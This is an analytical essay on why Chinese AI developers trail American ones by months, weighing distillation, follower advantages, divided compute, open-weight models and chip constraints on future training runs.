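A slowdown by American companies would show more clearly how much Chinese developers depend on them. The forum post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what China can build with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States, including smuggled chips, distillation and stolen or copied methods. If much of China's progress comes from these American sources, its developers would slow down along with the Americans, and a seven-month lead would take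 much longer than seven months to close. A successful crackdown on distillation would be another test, and it should affect new models within months, sooner than a loss of chips would.

### Fewer experiments and divided compute

A follower also needs less research, because once a product has shown that an approach works, others can skip many of the failed experiments. OpenAI demonstrated the value of long reasoning with o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. If the final training run uses a fifth of a programme's compute and experiments use the rest, a follower that skips half of the experiments needs 40% less compute for the same result. Nobody has measured how many experiments followers avoid, so this explanation is plausible but largely untested.

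Good researchers can also save compute by choosing better experiments. More than half of the researchers behind R1 had never left China to study or work, according to a Stanford analysis that Ostrovsky cites. The AI Futures Project doubts that talent can replace much compute, because researchers still have to test their ideas. In its model, even a thousand times as many excellent researchers would make progress only 25 times as fast.

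The remaining explanation is that no American developer can use all of America's compute. OpenAI had about 9% of the world's total at the end of 2025 and used about half of its compute to serve users. In 2025, the AI Futures Project expected China to concentrate most of its chips in one national project from 2026, which would have kept it only three to six months behind. No such project has appeared, so the actual lag of six to nine months is roughly consistent with that forecast.

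The split of computing power between research and serving customers helps to explain how ByteDance or Alibaba can keep up, but it does not explain how DeepSeek does. The half of OpenAI's computing power that went to research and training was equivalent to about 870,000 H100 chips. DeepSeek would have only a tenth of that even if it stopped serving customers. Its results must depend more on efficient methods, distillation or the advantages of following other developers, and the public evidence does not show which of these matters most.

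### What more compute buys

In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Heim argues that comparing single models overlooks the importance of total compute. China can gather enough chips for one leading model, but its total compute limits how many companies can compete at the frontier, how many ideas they can test and how many people can use the results. Heim compares compute to factory equipment. A company with a few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make as many units or try out as many new products.

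He predicted that China would match American models in 2025, but by Epoch AI's measure it did not quite do so. His main argument doesn't depend on that forecast. He suggests thinking of AI systems as virtual employees, whose number depends on the chips available to run them. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips could in theory process 6.9 trillion tokens a day with V4 Pro, the larger version of the model. If an AI agent read and wrote 100 million tokens a day, that would be enough for 69,000 agents.

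Developers can make up for part of a chip shortage by using smaller models for work those models do well enough. With V4 Flash, the same Huawei chips could process 24 trillion tokens a day and run 240,000 agents, 3.5 times as many as with V4 Pro. DeepSeek reported that an updated Flash, improved only by further training after the main run, outperformed the preview of V4 Pro on several coding and agent tests.

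Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers and companies care more about efficiency, adoption and AI in the physical world than about building the most capable model. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this partly to policy and partly to the constraints Chinese industry faces. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' parameters, so anyone can adapt and run the models. Rai (2026) notes in *Why China's Affordable AI Is a Worry for Silicon Valley* that these models perform almost as well as the best American ones without needing the most powerful hardware.

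According to Wing's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, Chinese open models processed about 61% of all tokens on OpenRouter by May 2026. OpenRouter lets software developers switch easily between models, so it attracts people who compare prices, and its figures exclude everyone who uses ChatGPT or buys directly from Anthropic. The gap in revenue still favors the American firms, as China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

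Open models weaken Heim's claim that a shortage of compute limits China's influence abroad. A company in Brazil can run DeepSeek's model on chips in Brazil or the United States, without China supplying any. But the chips' owner is paid for running it, and DeepSeek may earn nothing. Inside China, the number of agents that can run still depends on the chips Chinese companies can use. American companies can build small, cheap models too, so the full gap in chips remains wherever both sides choose the same kind of model.

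Cheap models have not reduced the demand for chips. Investors feared they would after R1 came out, and Nvidia's shares fell sharply. American technology companies have since raised their spending every year, because lower prices made it worthwhile to use AI for more tasks.

Like McGuire, Heim expects the shortage to hurt more as training runs grow. With its projected computing power, equivalent to 88,000 H100 chips, DeepSeek would need about four and a half years for a run ten times the size of Grok 4's. Better methods would have to cut the computation needed by 90% to bring that back to five and a half months. At the assumed threefold efficiency gain per year, that improvement would take about two years.
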